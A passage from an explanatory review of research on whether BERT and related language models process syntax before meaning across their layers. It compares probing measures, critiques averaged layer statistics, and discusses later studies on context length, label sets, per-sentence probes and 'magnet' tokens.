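| C | 60 | 60 | 66 | 72 | 72 | 2.5 |

Task A gains 8, 4, 1 and 1 points, so its expected layer is $(1\times8+2\times4+3\times1+4\times1)/14=1.6$. Tasks B and C have the same expected layer, although every layer helps with B and only the middle two help with C. A falling score also distorts the measure. If layer 4 lowered task A's score from 93 to 92, its expected layer would drop to 1.25, even though the gains from the first three layers were unchanged.

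### The order on average

Tenney and colleagues found the same general order with both measures in BERT-large, which has 24 contextual layers. The order of tasks was much the same in BERT-base, and the tasks appeared at about the same height relative to the total number of layers.

However, the two measures point to very different layers in BERT-large. The gains were mostly highest in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can predict many easy cases from shallow clues in early layers, while harder ones need higher layers. The weights tended to peak at or just above the last layer that improved the score. Because the two measures disagree, even averages don't identify a single BERT layer for dependencies.

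For syntactic tasks, the weights were concentrated on a few layers, but for more semantic tasks they often weren't. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to equal across all layers, and nearly every layer improved the score. Many named entities could be identified from layer 1, and the rest became identifiable gradually over the later layers.

This spread makes the averages hard to interpret. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, and equal gains from layers 1 to 24 give an expected layer of 12.5. A task whose gains are spread out will therefore have a higher expected layer than one whose gains come mostly in the first few layers, but this doesn't show that the information sits near the top.

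In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) correlated each task's place in the pipeline with three measures of its results in BERT-large. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which was not statistically significant with eight tasks. It was −0.869 for the unevenness of the gains, so how evenly a task's gains are spread predicts its place almost as well as its expected layer does.

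They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers only give the layers' order. That seems too strict, since a layer's number is also the number of rounds of computation completed by that point. Their alternative is still informative. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers by gain and used Kendall's τ to compare that ranking with the order of the layers. The value is 1 if the gains shrink steadily from bottom to top, 0 if they show no trend, and −1 if they grow steadily.

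| Task, in pipeline order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

The values generally fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as expected, with a correlation of −0.793. But coreference has a higher value than constituents, and all eight values are positive. Every task had its largest gain in one of the first four layers, six of them in layer 1. The tasks therefore differ more in how far up the layers their gains continue than in where the gains begin. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a pipeline no better than they fit a network in which all kinds of information develop in parallel, with meaning spread more evenly across the layers.

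ELMo's own contextual layers don't show the order found in BERT when measured by their mixing weights. Tenney and colleagues' appendix gives these weights for the same eight tasks, and layer 1 had the largest weight in all of them, including coreference.

### Changing the test sentences

In the translation encoders, the upper layers helped most with links between distant words. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested whether distance also affects the order in BERT-base. They repeated the expected-layer measurement for all eight tasks except parts of speech, and sorted the test items by context length, the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer items.

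At every range of context lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when the test used only dependencies with a context length of at least nine and entities with one of three to five, dependencies had the higher expected layer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose dependencies average layer 3 for short contexts and layer 6 for long ones, while entities average layer 4 for short contexts and layer 7 for long ones. If 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the entities are short, the overall average is 5.7 for dependencies and 4.3 for entities, so the order reverses.

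Slobodkin and colleagues varied the mixture of lengths separately for each task and could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks. They confirm the original measurements but reject the inference that the kind of task determines the layer. Many of the 196 orders require rather artificial test sets, and some differences remain when the lengths match. For example, constituents had a lower expected layer than semantic roles in every length range. Distance probably explains part of the order on average, but not all of it.

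### Changing the labels

A task such as semantic role labelling also has more than one set of labels, and linguists disagree about which is best. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three sets on the same sentences. PropBank uses a few numbered roles that closely follow syntax. VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as "agent" and "instrument". FrameNet has hundreds, each specific to a type of situation, such as "buyer" and "seller" for a purchase.

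They tested a 12-layer multilingual BERT in English and German. Their probe was a single linear layer, simpler than the one in the original edge-probing study. It also learned separate mixing weights for the verb and for its argument, so they could see which layers each word's information came from.

For the argument, the probe used much the same layers as a dependency probe, whichever labels it had to predict. For the verb, it used those layers with English PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels it relied on lower layers that also served to identify the word itself.

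So probes for the labels that carry more meaning drew on lower layers, the opposite of what "syntax below, meaning above" predicts. This is probably because a probe can't choose between "buyer" and "seller" without knowing whether the verb is "buy" or "sell". German PropBank supports this explanation. Its roles were converted from FrameNet-style annotation and kept their meaning within each type of situation, and its verbs showed the same pattern as those in VerbNet and FrameNet.

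Kuznetsov and Gurevych otherwise confirm the general order, with word-level tasks at the bottom and a test of whether one sentence follows from another higher up. They also partly explain why proto-roles seemed so spread out across layers. When they probed each property separately, the probes for properties typical of agents, such as awareness, mostly used the same layers for the argument as the dependency probes did. For the verb, no layers clearly stood out. A single set of weights for all properties and both words would hide these differences.

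Labels matter in another way too. Researchers often cite a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) alongside the edge-probing results, because it reported surface information in BERT-base's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. It used ten tasks about whole sentences, similar to those in the multilingual ELMo study. Niu and colleagues list the best layer for each:

| Group | Best layers |
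|---|---|
| Surface (2 tasks) | 3, 4 |
| Syntax (3 tasks) | 6, 7, 9 |
| Meaning (5 tasks) | 6, 7, 9, 9, 12 |

The surface tasks clearly peak at lower layers than the others. Between syntax and meaning, Kendall's τ is only 0.269, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the two groups can't be distinguished by layer. But three of the five "meaning" tasks are about verb tense and the number of the subject and object, and Niu and colleagues agree with one of the paper's reviewers that these are arguably syntactic. Moving them to the syntax group raises τ to 0.60. That leaves only two meaning tasks, too few to establish that syntax peaks below meaning, but the evidence against that order is weaker than 0.269 suggests.

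The peaks themselves are shallow. Accuracy on tense, for instance, differs by only 0.3% between layers 6 and 11.

### The order within one sentence

Tenney and colleagues followed some sentences through BERT-base to see at which layer the probes changed their predictions. One began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "toronto" is a sports team that lost. According to their poster, by layer 2 or 3 the predicted semantic role of "toronto" had settled correctly as the thing acted on, but the entity label changed from a place to an organisation only over layers 3 to 7. A pipeline would label the entity before assigning the role.

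The other main example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", mostly follows the usual order. The part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to part of a name in layers 3 to 5, and its entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. Agent appeared among the probe's predicted roles in layers 6 to 9. In another sentence, "today" was the name of a television show, and the probe labelled it as a show by layer 4, before its labels for phrase type and part of speech were correct.

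These cases prove that the order can reverse, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because Tenney and colleagues looked for unusual sentences with several ambiguous labels. With BERT-base, the probe already gets 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" interprets the traces as BERT using a higher-level decision to revise a lower-level one, but the traces only show which label became readable first. The word "playoffs" could help BERT work out both that "toronto" is a team and that somebody beat it, without using one conclusion to reach the other.

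Niu and colleagues measured the variation between sentences more systematically. A scalar mix learns one set of layer weights for all sentences, so they built a probe called GridLoc, which computes separate layer weights for each sentence and also weights its words. They trained it on BERT-base for the ten sentence-level tasks, using 20 random seeds.

The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for the depth of the parse tree to 2.4 for tense, and for six of the ten tasks it was at least one layer. Some of this variation comes from the probe rather than from BERT. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.2 with one random seed and 0.8 with another.

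The words GridLoc relied on were much more stable. To predict tense, it put weight on the verb or its ending in nearly every layer. The exception was tree depth, for which it used prepositions at an average layer of 3.2 and nouns at an average layer of 7.3. Words from the same level of the pipeline can therefore be useful at quite different layers.

In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) examined which hidden words BERT's layers predict, without training a probe. They found the same general order of layers as the probing studies, but the layers for syntax and meaning differed between word classes. An average over all words in a sentence would blur that difference.

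### Word identity and inflection in models of 2025

Li and Subramani also report how well a linear probe could identify a word's lexeme (its base word) and its inflection at each layer of their 25 models, using data from six languages.

Accuracy on lexemes began between 0.8 and 1.0 in the English models and fell with depth. It fell most steeply in BERT and similar encoders, and less in the large models that predict text from left to right. Among the languages, accuracy on lexemes fell most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy on inflection stayed near 0.9 or above at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was usually between 0.8 and 0.9.

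The first result agrees with ELMo, whose layer 2 also made the current word harder to identify than layer 1 did. The second requires a change to the usual description. Word form is readable at the bottom, as in ELMo, but it stays readable almost all the way up. (ELMo's part-of-speech scores, which also fell only slightly at layer 2, hint at the same thing.)

Li and Subramani acknowledge that some of the gap between lexemes and inflections could arise because lexemes are harder to identify. There are far more lexemes than inflections, so each lexeme has fewer training examples, and rare words caused most of the errors.

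### From phrases to clauses

If BERT builds syntax step by step, small phrases should appear before the structure of the whole clause. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this by combining the structural probe with the expected layer. At each layer, the probe receives a scalar mix of all layers up to that point and predicts the parse tree. The score is the share of correct links, calculated separately for links inside a phrase, such as the one between "positive" and "reviews", and for links between the main verb and its direct dependents.

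The researchers used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and trained the probe with five random seeds. In both sizes of BERT and in all four sentence types, the main verb's links had a higher expected layer than the links inside phrases. This supports an order from small to large structures, like the one Blevins and colleagues saw in most of their LSTMs. The distance between linked words may also contribute, because an adjective usually stands next to its noun, while other words often separate a verb from its object.

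GPT-2 showed no such order. The two kinds of links had nearly the same expected layers in its small and medium versions. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, as the forward half of ELMo does, so BERT's order may depend on access to the whole sentence.

The study also linked the timing to BERT's own predictions, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed in subject–verb agreement. BERT-base preferred the ungrammatical sentence in 16 pairs, where the main verb's links tended to appear too early. BERT-large made the same error in 17 pairs, where the links appeared too late. *Derivational Probing* suggests that there is an optimal layer for connecting the clause, but this is only a possibility because the errors were so few and the two models showed opposite patterns.

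### Magnets instead of probes

All the evidence from trained probes is open to the objection that the probe learned part of the task itself. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) responds to Niu and colleagues' criticism without using probes. Penn also co-wrote the paper by Niu and colleagues.

Their method uses both the angles and the lengths of vectors. For a token $u$ at some layer, they fit a line through the cosines and lengths of all the token vectors $v_i$ in the text:

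$$\lVert v_i\rVert\approx a+b\cos(u,v_i)$$

If the line fits well, $u$ is a "magnet", and its strength is $R^2$, the share of variance the line explains. The magnet is "repelling" if $b$ is negative, which means vectors that point the same way as $u$ tend to be short, and "attracting" if $b$ is positive, which means they tend to be long. These names are metaphors, since the fit doesn't show that $u$ causes the other vectors' lengths.

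They applied this to 100 English paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each. In the early layers of all five, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "of". The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth.

This supports the lower half of the order reported for ELMo, because a grammatical distinction is prominent in the early layers without any training on labels. It provides little evidence about the upper half, because the late magnets don't separate function words from content words and nothing in their geometry indicates that they are semantic.

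To connect the late layers to meaning, Liu and colleagues used two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one for part-of-speech tagging and one for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They set the vectors of strong magnets to zero, choosing repelling magnets in the early layers and attracting magnets in the late layers. For comparison, they also zeroed the vectors of equally many random tokens. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

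| Layer | Tagging, random tokens (%) | Tagging, magnets (%) | Sentiment, random tokens (%) | Sentiment, magnets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

The paper's original accuracies, 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, are probably swapped. Tagging accuracy is very unlikely to have risen to exactly 94.9% in four different conditions. More likely, 94.9% is the original tagging score, and the tagging model had no strong attracting magnets to remove at layers 10 and 11. If so, only the results at layer 12 can show whether late magnets matter for tagging. Removing the magnets at that layer lowered accuracy by about 5 points in tagging and 22 in sentiment.

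The clearest early contrast between the tasks is at layer 2, where removing magnets instead of random tokens lowered the tagging score by another 67 points and the sentiment score by only 3. At layer 1, performance on both tasks suffered badly, given that guessing would score about 50% on sentiment.

Even the clear contrasts could have another explanation. Tagging and sentiment differ in more than syntax and meaning, because tagging needs a label for every token and sentiment needs one label for the whole text. Deleting the vector of "the" in layer 1 also removes the word itself and everything BERT would have computed from it. Tagging accuracy of 6.8% is probably lower than BERT would get by giving every word the most common tag, which suggests a general breakdown rather than the loss of one kind of information.

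The experiment therefore doesn't establish a sequence of processing steps. To show that BERT works out semantic roles from a parse, researchers would have to damage the parse in a lower layer, leave the words intact, and find that the roles become harder to decode from higher layers. The results might be hard to interpret, because Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers can partly rebuild what an intervention removes from earlier ones.
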